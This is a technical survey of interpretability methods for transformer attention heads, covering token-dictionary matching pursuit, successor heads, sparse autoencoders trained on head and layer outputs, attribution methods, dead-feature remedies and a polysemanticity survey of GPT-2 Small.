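Labelling learned features is slow and subjective. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) avoids this step by using the rows of the unembedding matrix as a fixed dictionary for $W_O z$. Each row already has a label because it belongs to one token, and adding the row to the final residual stream raises that token's score.

The algorithm is simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, which codes the head's outputs on many texts together. Let $r_s$ be the part of the output on text $s$ that the code does not yet explain, and $u_j$ the direction of token $j$. At the start, $r_s$ is the whole output. Each round adds the token

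$$p = \arg\max_j \sum_s \lvert r_s \cdot u_j \rvert$$

and then recomputes the strengths of all tokens chosen so far by least squares, separately for each text. The remainder shrinks, and the search repeats until the code has the desired number of tokens. All texts share the same tokens but have their own strengths.

Recomputing the strengths corrects the main weakness of plain matching pursuit. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, least squares gives features 1 and 2 their correct strengths once the algorithm has selected both. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. Basile and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a single step of matching pursuit on a single text.

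The method found heads with coherent token lists when applied to Mistral-7B on questions from the TriviaQA quiz dataset. The top five tokens for head 14 of layer 25 were December, July, April, October and February. Those for head 27 of layer 18 were COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the same procedure for the same model.

Basile and colleagues searched for a concept by restricting the dictionary to words for it, such as country names, and ranking all heads by the share of their variance that these words explained, typically after 50 rounds. They then reversed the top heads by multiplying their outputs by −1. Reversing eight heads, less than 1% of the total, noticeably reduced the model's performance on quiz questions with a country as the answer, and reduced it less on other questions. Reversing random heads from the same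 layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens also reduced performance, but equally on both groups of questions.

The same intervention reduced toxic text. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of its original level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Heads chosen with the logit lens gave 71% and 68%, and random heads gave 113% and 95%. With eight heads on the second set, however, choosing them with the logit lens worked slightly better.

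Basile and colleagues also reversed the outputs of 16 heads selected for colour words in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images. This removed almost all colour words from its captions, while a standard score for caption quality stayed above 80% of the original. One caption, for example, still mentioned a dachshund in a sweater but no longer said the sweater was pink. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by 5 increased the number of target words by more than 60% for colour, sentiment and quantity.

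The random controls support the ranking of heads. But the interventions reverse or amplify a whole head, including everything it carries apart from colours or countries, so they don't test the individual directions in the code. Using the vocabulary as the dictionary is also limiting, because it suits late-layer heads that write almost directly to the prediction. The earlier head in an induction circuit writes something like "the preceding token was Harry". That direction need not resemble the one that predicts "Harry" or any other token, so a code made of tokens would describe the head badly or misleadingly.

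### Coding what a head reads

A dictionary can also describe a head's input. Suppose the residual stream at position $j$ is a sum of features $d_m$ with strengths $f_m$. With the attention weight fixed and layer normalisation left aside, the head moves

$$A_{ij} \sum_m f_m\, W_O W_V\, d_m$$

from position $j$ to position $i$. Each input feature therefore has its own fixed output, and one can find out what the head does with a feature by multiplying its direction by the OV matrix.

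In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used this approach on heads that turn a token into the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "one" into "two". To find these heads, they passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP and a head's OV circuit, then converted the result into token scores. A head counted as a successor head if the correct successor scored highest among the tokens in its sequence for more than half of the tokens they tried. They found successor heads in models from three families, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

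Their case study was head 0 of layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B. They trained SAEs on the output of the first MLP for number words, months, letters and other ordered tokens. The head reads this output from the residual stream. For each token, they then looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the correct successor.

On average, 58.5% of the numbers with the same last digit, for example 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93, had the same most important feature. For each last digit, Gould and colleagues averaged the most common such feature over 100 training runs, which gave ten directions $f_0$ to $f_9$ for numbers modulo 10. Multiplying $f_3$ by the head's OV matrix raises the scores of numbers that end in 4, so these directions are part of what the head acts on.

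The study is convincing mainly because other methods support the SAE's results. A linear classifier trained to predict the last digit from the same vectors learned directions whose cosine similarity to the SAE's averaged about 0.71. The classifier was trained only on numerals, but it also gave the correct position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and letters. Individual neurons in the first MLP were periodic too, and ten was the most common period among the 16 most important for incrementing numbers.

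Gould and colleagues also edited the input by subtracting a multiple of $f_5$ from the vector for "fifth" and adding the same multiple of $f_7$. This should give something like "seventh", and the head turned the result into "eighth", as expected. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because successor heads are biased towards larger numbers.

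That bias shows that the ten features don't fully account for the head, as does the 58.5% figure, since many of the remaining numbers have a different most important feature. The SAE's task was also easy, because Gould and colleagues already knew what the head did and trained on a narrow set of tokens where the relevant feature was bound to vary. Their features are in a vector that many heads can read, and only the OV matrix shows what this head does with them. Successor heads are also polysemantic, and a dictionary trained on ordered tokens can't reveal their other tasks.

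### Testing SAEs on a known circuit

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran their intervention test on the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found for the sentence about Mary and John. They tested the heads' queries, keys, values and outputs $z$, only at the token positions that matter for the task.

Their comparison dictionary needs no optimisation. Each prompt has three attributes: the name to predict (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, the feature is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the average on all prompts. The reconstruction is the overall average plus three features:

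$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Mary has one vector as the name to predict and another as the repeated name. To edit an activation, one subtracts one feature, such as $u_{\text{Mary}}$, and adds another, such as $u_{\text{Anna}}$. In nearly all cases where the model's answer could show a difference, more than 80% of these edits matched the effect of changing the prompt itself. This shows that these heads have a simple sparse description, at least on this task.

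SAEs trained on the same kind of prompt recovered part of it. Changing two to six features was enough to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to predict. These edits changed more of the activation than the supervised edits did. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more feature changes for a clear effect, which sometimes meant replacing almost the entire reconstruction. They did no better on this test than SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen directions.

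The features were often interpretable. Even the SAEs trained on web text had many features that matched a name or a small group of names, consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings about each head. So an SAE can find interpretable features in a head and still be a poor tool for changing what the head does.

Makelov and colleagues traced two failures in detail, both in the queries of head 10.0 at the last token. They call one occlusion. The queries contain both names, and removing either changes the correct name's lead by about 0.5 logits. Yet across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, the SAEs learned features for many of the names to predict and hardly any for the repeated names. This is probably because the features for the name to predict are slightly larger in magnitude. As Makelov and colleagues weakened those features, the SAEs learned features for more of the repeated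 names.

The opposite problem is over-splitting. The order of the two names has only two possible values, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts that had the same order and no other apparent connection. SAEs with different starting values or training data found similar groups more often than chance would explain, so the splitting was not just noise.

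A toy model suggests that the objective itself encourages splitting. Makelov and colleagues generated activations from two round clouds of points, which a person would describe with two features. An SAE with enough randomly placed features achieved a lower loss than the ideal two-feature SAE, for any sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data, so better training would not prevent splitting in this case.

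These results may not generalise far. They come from one task in one small model, the SAEs were not carefully tuned, and people chose the three attributes, which the model's own features need not match. But occlusion is worrying for any head because it hides a feature that affects the model's output, and nobody would notice without already knowing what to look for.

### Crowding in 64 dimensions

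A single head also has limited room. The Welch bound gives the least overlap that a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can have.

Take $n$ directions of unit length in $d$ dimensions and form the $n \times n$ matrix of their dot products. The diagonal contains $n$ ones, so the eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are above zero. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the $d$ eigenvalues are equal, which gives $d\,(n/d)^2 = n^2/d$. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ remaining entries gives

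$$\text{average } \cos^2 \ \ge\ \frac{n^2/d - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

At least one pair must reach this average, so its absolute cosine is at least the square root of the average. That is about 0.12 for 1,024 directions in 64 dimensions and about 0.035 for 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, although both have 16 directions per dimension.

Adding directions hardly changes the bound once they far outnumber the dimensions. With unlimited directions in 64 dimensions, the bound rises only to 1/8, which Makelov and colleagues give as the typical cosine between two random vectors in that space. Even in a perfectly arranged dictionary of 1,024 directions, the directions therefore overlap almost as much on average as random ones.

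Suppose ten features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps have this minimum size and random signs. The dot product with one feature's direction then includes interference of about $\sqrt9 \times 0.12 = 0.36$ from the other nine, compared with 0.10 in the larger space. An encoder that estimates strengths with a single linear map will make many mistakes with this much interference, though iterative methods can tolerate more.

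The comparison slightly overstates the single head's disadvantage, because a dictionary in 768 dimensions would have to cover a whole layer. If every head in the layer had the same number of active features, 12 times as many features would interfere, and the interference would again be $\sqrt{108} \times 0.035 \approx 0.36$. Crowding is a particular problem for one head on tokens where an unusually large share of the layer's active features falls within its 64 dimensions.

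### Arbitrary coordinates

As shown earlier, replacing $z$ with $Rz$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $R$, does not affect the model. It can affect a dictionary fitted to $z$, however, because the fit minimises squared error in the chosen coordinates. A reconstruction error $e = z - \hat z$ becomes $Re$, so the objective is $\lVert Re \rVert^2$ instead of $\lVert e \rVert^2$. The two are equal when $R$ is a rotation, but not in general.

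Rescaling one coordinate of $z$ can determine whether sparse coding detects a feature. Suppose feature A is active at 0.1 along the first coordinate and feature B at 1 along the second. With the L1 objective and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, the best strength for a feature that overlaps with no other is its true strength minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative, so A gets 0 and B gets 0.8. Multiplying the first row of $W_V$ by ten and dividing the first column of $W_O$ by ten leaves the head's output unchanged but raises A's strength in $z$ to 1, so A also gets 0.8.

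| | Original coordinates | First coordinate times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A in $z$ | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Feature B in $z$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Squared error if A is missing | 0.01 | 1 |
| Best strength for A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Best strength for B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the original coordinates, the code never uses feature A. After the change, A is as prominent as B, although the model computes the same thing. The scaling also changes angles. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98, so an SAE could easily merge them into one feature.

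A tenfold imbalance is probably rare in real models. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which discourages very uneven scales between $W_V$ and $W_O$. But balancing the sizes of the weights doesn't make a coordinate's scale reflect its effect on the model's predictions.

Queries and keys have the same freedom, since multiplying the queries by $R$ and the keys by the inverse transpose of $R$ leaves every attention score unchanged. If a small difference in magnitude determines which names an SAE finds in head 10.0, then another choice of coordinates might reverse the occlusion, revealing the repeated names and hiding the others, without changing the head's behaviour.

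Fitting the dictionary to $W_O z$ is a simple remedy for outputs. The error is then $W_O e$, which stays the same under a change of basis $R$ because $W_O R^{-1} R e = W_O e$. O'Neill and Bui, and Basile and colleagues, both work with this version. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small can't be stretched as freely as $z$, because layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its overall size, so stretching one direction would change the result. The remedy doesn't reduce crowding, since $W_O z$ still varies in only 64 dimensions. A small squared error in the stream also doesn't guarantee a small effect on the prediction.

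A dictionary for a single head would still have two gaps even with ideal coordinates and plenty of room. If several heads write a feature together, each head's contribution may be too weak for its own dictionary to include. Also, $z$ contains what the head collected but not why it attended where it did, so a dictionary for $z$ doesn't explain the QK circuit.

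## One dictionary for all the heads of a layer

To capture features that several heads write together, Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on $z_{\text{cat}}$, the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer. In GPT-2 Small, a feature's direction can then lie within one head's 64 coordinates or extend over the coordinates of all 12 heads. They call the result an attention output SAE, and it splits the vector as follows:

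$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each direction $d_i$ has length one, and each strength $f_i$ is at least zero. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Including $\varepsilon$ makes the equation exact, so a researcher can substitute the right-hand side into the running model, set one strength to zero, and know that any change in the prediction comes from removing that feature.

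Most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension, but those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. The training method was close to the basic one, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and each SAE took one night to train on a single GPU.

### Which heads write a feature

In $z_{\text{cat}}$, the position of a number shows which head it came from. The same is true of a feature's direction, so one can cut $d_i$ into 12 slices $d_{i,1}$ to $d_{i,12}$, one per head. Weight-based head attribution takes the length of a slice, relative to the lengths of all the slices, as the head's share in the feature:

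$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2}$$

Suppose a feature's direction has length one and only two of its slices are non-zero, with lengths 0.8 and 0.6 (their squares add up to one). The lengths add up to 1.4, so the first head gets 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and the second gets 43%.

The formula tends to understate how concentrated a feature is in one head. Squared lengths would give 64% and 36% in this example, and the gap between the two measures grows when a feature has many small slices. If a feature has one slice of length 0.9 and 11 equal slices of about 0.13, the main head gets 38% by the formula but 81% by squared length.

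The score also depends on the scale of each head's coordinates, which is partly arbitrary, as the rescaling example for a single head showed. Kissane and colleagues call slice length a proxy and mostly use the score to rank features by how much they depend on a given head, which is safer than taking the percentages literally.

### Which tokens a feature comes from

Weight-based attribution is the same for every text. To explain why a feature is active on a particular token, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution, or DFA, which starts from the encoder. Leaving offsets aside, the value that the encoder computes before the ReLU is the dot product of its row $w_i$ with $z_{\text{cat}}$. This is a sum over heads, and each head output is itself a weighted sum of values from source positions. Write $A_{kj}$ for the weight that head $k$ gives to position $j$, and $v_{kj}$ for its value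 there. Then

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k}\cdot z_k = \sum_k \sum_j A_{kj}\,(w_{i,k}\cdot v_{kj})$$

Every term belongs to one head and one source token. Summing the terms for each head gives DFA by head, and summing them for each source token gives DFA by source position. The table shows a made-up example with two heads and three source tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
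| Head A | 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 1.20 |
| Head B | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 2.1 = 1.68 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 1.80 |
| Both | 1.13 | 1.80 | 0.07 | 3.00 |

Head B supplies 60% of the activation, mostly from the second token, but it could still have the smaller share, 43%, in the weight-based score. The two measures can disagree because the weight-based score uses the decoder and doesn't depend on the text, while the activation share uses the encoder and the values on this text.

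One feature in a two-layer model is active on the last "black" in the text "blackboard: shared black" and raises the score of "board". From the examples alone, it could be labelled as a feature for the word "black", but DFA by source position points to the earlier "board", which suggests induction instead.

The split is exact only if the attention weights are fixed, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended to those tokens. Some terms can also be negative, so one token's large contribution may partly cancel another's.

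### Tracing a feature back through the layers

The values that a head collects come from the residual stream. If one also fixes the scaling in layer normalisation, a feature's activation is linear in everything that earlier layers wrote there. Recursive direct feature attribution uses this to trace a feature back through several attention layers:

1. Choose an active attention feature at some token and split its activation by source position.
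2. At an important source position, split the residual stream into features using a separate SAE for the residual stream. This shows which of them the heads picked up.
3. Split one of these features into the contributions of the token embedding, the position embedding and each earlier attention layer and MLP.
4. Split an important attention layer's contribution into its own SAE features, choose one and start again from there.

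In the example "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", Kissane and colleagues trace the most active layer 10 feature at the final token, "'t". The largest contribution to this feature, 0.52, comes from "is", followed by 0.31 from "friend" and 0.11 from "Dave". One of the residual features at "is" gets much of its strength from attention layers 2 and 3, including a layer 2 feature for tokens that follow "Dave". The model therefore seems to move information about Dave first to "is" and from there to the final token.

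The same example shows how much the method can miss. At "is", the largest contribution is the residual SAE's error, at 0.13, while the top feature contributes 0.07. The feature that is traced back gets more from the MLP in layer 5 than from either attention layer. The trace can't continue through an MLP because MLPs are not linear, so it finds only routes between attention layers, which may not be the main ones.

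### How good the dictionaries are

Kissane and colleagues evaluated an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 Small, one layer of GELU-2L (a two-layer model for interpretability research), and one layer of Gemma-2B (a Google model with about 2 billion parameters). The intervals cover the uncertainty from sampling only 30 features per SAE.

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
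|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
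| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

The codes for GPT-2 Small are very sparse. Even layer 9, with 21 active features across 12 heads, averages fewer than two per head. Kissane and colleagues generally aimed for about 20 active features and 80% of the loss, similar to the figures Bricken et al. reported for an MLP. They think their results are probably far from the best possible trade-off between the two.

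These loss percentages can't be compared directly with those for the residual stream, because setting one attention layer to zero usually raises the loss much less than setting the residual stream to zero. Kissane and colleagues therefore recommend also recording the raw losses.

The average share of interpretable features over the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small is 80%. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way for all 360 features together, but it is large for a single layer. Layer 8 very likely has a lower share than layer 4, since their intervals don't overlap, but the difference between layers 7 and 10 could easily be chance.

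The judgements are a bigger worry. Two of the paper's authors rated each feature by looking at its 20 strongest examples, some weaker examples, the tokens it promotes, and both kinds of attribution. They set a fairly high bar, usually a clear pattern in all 20 strongest examples. But a person who expects a pattern can often find one. The paper also reports no comparison with randomly initialised SAEs, which Korznikov and colleagues found can score almost as well on automated versions of this test.

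They tested the "board" feature more strictly by writing a simple rule that detects when "board" should come next by induction. The rule nearly always applied when the feature was strongly active, but many weaker activations were false positives. In a million tokens, they found 68 where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. In all 68, "board" was clearly not the right continuation, often because the text contained a stronger repetition of something else. This is good evidence for one feature, but the method needs a hypothesis simple enough to program, and many features don't have one.

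Gemma-2B did worse on every measure in the table, with 90 active features, 75% of the loss recovered and 66% judged interpretable. These figures come from one layer of one model, with a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features and a different training loss, and the interval for interpretability overlaps with that of most GPT-2 Small layers. They are therefore not enough to conclude that attention is harder to decompose in larger models.

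### Before or after the output matrix

An SAE could also reconstruct the layer's final output, $W_O z_{\text{cat}}$, where $W_O$ is now the large output matrix for all the heads. Kissane and colleagues expected this to give the same features as reconstructing $z_{\text{cat}}$, since the two vectors differ only by a linear map, but they trained only on $z_{\text{cat}}$ and did not test this.

As with a change of coordinates for a single head, the expectation would be right if $W_O$ were a rotation. It fails if heads write to overlapping directions. Take two heads with one coordinate each, both writing to the same direction $c$:

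$$z_{\text{cat}} = (z_1, z_2), \qquad W_O z_{\text{cat}} = (z_1 + z_2)\,c$$

If sometimes only the first head is active and sometimes only the second, a dictionary for $z_{\text{cat}}$ needs two orthogonal features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A dictionary for the output needs only one, because $W_O$ maps both to $c$. If the heads often produce (1, −1), the dictionary for $z_{\text{cat}}$ will also have to represent a pattern that $W_O$ cancels, so it never reaches the residual stream.

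Real output matrices are far from rotations. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that $W_O$ greatly weakens some directions of $z_{\text{cat}}$ in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The training loss for an SAE on $z_{\text{cat}}$ penalizes errors in those directions as much as errors in directions that the rest of the model can use. The two dictionaries probably agree on most strong features and disagree on features in the weakened directions, though finding out how much would require training both.

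The choice also affects attribution. After $W_O$ has mixed the heads, a decoder direction no longer has slices that belong to individual heads, so weight-based attribution is lost. DFA still works, because the output is a sum over heads:

$$w_i \cdot W_O z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_k w_i \cdot W_O^{(k)} z_k$$

Here $W_O^{(k)}$ is head $k$'s output matrix. If an SAE is trained on the final output, one can therefore still split its activations on any text by head and source token.

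### Open dictionaries for attention

Kissane and colleagues released all the SAEs in their evaluation, and public suites now cover much larger models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) includes attention SAEs for every layer of the 2.6B and 9B Gemma 2 models. Each layer has one dictionary of about 16,000 features and a larger one of about 66,000 in the 2.6B model and 131,000 in the 9B model. These SAEs code $z_{\text{cat}}$, while the Llama Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, code the final attention output. Comparing features between the two suites therefore also means comparing activations before and after $W_O$.

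The successor to Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 3 models. The page *Gemma-3-27B* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, dates the release to December 2025. For the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists attention SAEs with many sizes and sparsity levels at four depths, and a smaller selection for every layer.

Such releases don't always include attention. The Qwen-Scope suite, for Alibaba's Qwen models, lists only the residual stream on its card for Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Features in the stream may well have come from attention heads, but a residual SAE can't separate what attention wrote in a layer from what was already there.

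### Why so many features die

The interpretability scores above cover only live features, because Kissane and colleagues excluded every feature that never activated in 100,000 inputs. The dead share in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries ranged from 5% in layer 4 to 84% in layer 11, even though training used resampling, which repeatedly gives inactive features new starting values. The 63% for layer 11 therefore describes only about 3,900 of its 24,576 features. Some of the excluded features may be genuine but very rare.

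Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a feature as dead only if it never activated over 10 million tokens. In the Llama Scope suite, they found many more dead features in the SAEs for attention outputs than in those for the residual stream and most MLP outputs. They link this to the fact that attention outputs vary strongly in only some of the available directions.

#### Measuring effective dimension

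Their measure starts with a large matrix that has one activation per row, after subtracting the average activation. Singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_k$, proportional to the standard deviation of the activations in that direction. Dividing by the sum of the singular values turns them into shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

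$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If the activations vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is exactly $m$. If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 1.38, so the weaker direction adds about 0.38.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has 4,096 dimensions but an effective rank of about 2,520, or roughly 60% of the full dimension. Wang and colleagues report that the figure is typically about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The table lists the effective rank for the middle layers of other models, both as a number and as a share of the full dimension.

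| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

Attention outputs have a much lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but the residual stream has the lowest rank of all in the last two rows.

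An attention output with an effective rank of 60% can still use the other 40% of its dimensions. In Llama's middle layer, about 75% of the attention output's singular values are more than 1% of the largest one. But the model's predictions depend on fewer directions than the effective rank suggests. Keeping only the strongest 39% of directions recovers over 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs and the residual stream require 95% or more of their directions for the same recovery.

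#### Where the missing dimensions go

The attention output could have a low rank because $z_{\text{cat}}$ already does, or because $W_O$ weakens some directions. Wang and colleagues separated the two by splitting the output's variance along a given direction into how much $z_{\text{cat}}$ varies along the matching direction before $W_O$, multiplied by how strongly $W_O$ scales that direction. Among the strongest output directions, differences in output variance come mostly from the variance of $z_{\text{cat}}$. The sharp drop in variance among the weakest directions comes mainly from $W_O$.

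The likely reason is overlap between heads. In a standard transformer, the heads together have as many output dimensions as the residual stream, so they can fill the stream only if no two heads share a direction. Two 64-dimensional heads that share 32 dimensions cover 96 dimensions instead of 128. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank to this overlap, whereas the February 2026 preprint emphasizes $W_O$ more and offers overlap as an intuitive explanation.

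The two accounts are compatible, because the columns of $W_O$ are the heads' output directions, and overlap between columns can make a matrix weaken some directions. But a head that used its own 64 dimensions very unevenly would have a similar effect without any overlap. The analysis of variance doesn't distinguish these cases.

#### Why random starting directions are wasteful

SAE training usually starts with random feature directions. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts, on average, for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. If the activation lies in a subspace of 768 dimensions, a random direction within that subspace accounts for 1/768, more than five times as much. Random features drawn from the full space therefore start out pointing mostly in directions where there is little to reconstruct. A TopK SAE with $k = 50$ selects only 50 features on each token, so a feature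 that starts out poorly aligned with the activations may stay dead.

This mechanism is plausible, but Wang and colleagues leave the cause open, and their figures suggest that rank is only part of it. With 32,768 features and 32 active per token, the share of dead features for attention outputs was 90%, 80% and 70% in layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, falling as the effective rank rose. The residual stream had nearly the same effective rank in all three layers, yet 7%, 46% and 0.3% of its features were dead. Sparsity also matters. With 128 active features per token, the shares for attention outputs were 57%, 26% and 39%, so layer 15 had a smaller share of dead features than layer 23 despite its lower rank.

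#### Starting in the right subspace

Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting point:

1. Collect a sample of attention outputs and subtract their average.
2. Find the directions of greatest variation by singular value decomposition and keep the strongest ones. In most of the experiments this meant 768 of 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder directions as usual and project them onto the subspace spanned by the directions kept.
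4. Copy the decoder directions into the encoder and train normally.

After step 4, the features can leave the subspace. Subspaces of 256 to 2,048 dimensions worked well. Starting the features in a random subspace of the same size gave worse results, so the benefit comes from choosing the directions in which the data vary.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with plain TopK and with the auxiliary loss that Gao et al. used to revive dead features. They ran the comparison on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and 50 active per token. The table shows averages over three runs.

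| | Plain TopK | Auxiliary loss | Active subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead features | 16,144 (49%) | 55 | 4 |
| Normalised squared error | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.0084 | 0.0080 | 0.0078 |

Reviving almost half the dictionary lowered the reconstruction error by only about 5%. This is a useful improvement for almost no extra computation, but its small size suggests the dead features would not have added much. The gain is under 2% compared with the auxiliary loss, which already prevents most dead features.

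In a dictionary with a million features, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%, but this required SparseAdam as well as active subspace initialisation. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients for every feature. These go stale while a feature is inactive, so the update can be far too large when the feature next activates. SparseAdam updates a feature's weights and averages only when the feature is active. Without SparseAdam, active subspace initialisation left more dead features than the auxiliary loss at the largest sizes, although its reconstruction was still better.

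Other layers and models show a similar pattern. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the new starting point left 5,308 features dead, compared with 98 for the auxiliary loss and 25,836 for plain TopK, but it again gave the lowest error. The number of dead features is a poor guide to which dictionary is better, because the auxiliary loss can keep features alive that hardly contribute to the reconstruction. The same starting point also reduced the number of inactive heads in Lorsa, a sparse replacement for the whole attention layer.

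The method's benefit depends on how training begins. It did little for JumpReLU SAEs that started with many active features and gradually became sparser, and it failed for TopK SAEs trained in the same way. Wang and colleagues think the features drift out of the subspace during the early phase. They suggest training on a lower-dimensional version of the data first and returning to the full space once the code is sparse. The gains were minimal for the residual stream, where fewer features die.

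In a blind rating of 50 features from each kind of SAE, 31 from the new method and 30 from plain TopK showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The new method's extra live features seem to be about as interpretable as the others, so its larger live dictionary gives researchers more interpretable features to study.

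## What the features show about particular heads

Kissane and colleagues used a dictionary for each layer of GPT-2 Small to list what each of the model's 144 heads appears to do. Labels from an SAE are only hypotheses, so the researchers also tested some of them with experiments that don't use an SAE.

### A survey of all 144 heads

For each head, the researchers ranked the features in its layer by the head's share of each feature's direction and kept the top ten. One author then inspected these ten features and noted what they had in common.

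The features become more abstract up to about layer 9. In layers 0 to 3, most respond to single words or word pairs, and the top six features of head 0.1 are all variants of "of". In later layers, head 7.9 has features for phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" and "for which", and head 8.1 copies prepositions from earlier in the text. The features in the last layer are mostly about grammar again.

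The results agreed with earlier studies of individual heads. For example, all the top features of head 4.11 pointed to the previous token, a behaviour Wang and colleagues had already found when they mapped the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. The agreement is more convincing because the annotator mostly did not know beforehand which heads others had studied.

| Top ten features of the head | Heads | Share |
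|---|---|---|
| all related | 14 | 9.7% |
| all related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The estimate that about 90% of heads are polysemantic comes from counting every head outside the first row, or 130 of 144, as having more than one role. These heads may still be interpretable. If the heads in the second row also counted as having a single role, the figure would be 85%.

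Kissane and colleagues regard 90% as a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to rule out a single role, while ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has just one. Ten is a small sample, since most of the dictionaries have about 2,000 features per head and a single behaviour can take up hundreds of them. In the two-layer model GELU-2L, they found 586 features with an attribution share of at least 60% for one induction head. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 features that depended little on that head. If such a head also had a rarer second role, its top ten features could easily all be about induction.

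But the survey can also overcount polysemantic heads, so 90% is not a strict lower bound. An SAE may learn a spurious feature, and the ranking always returns ten features even if the head contributes little to them. The count also depends on how broadly one describes a role. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and make related words more likely. The annotator marked the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but "tracks the topic" could count as one role.

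According to *Copy Suppression*, head 10.7 has one main role across the model's entire training distribution. It lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict that token and it already occurs in the text. This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect. A dictionary that gives each suppressed token its own feature could make this one operation look like many unrelated ones.

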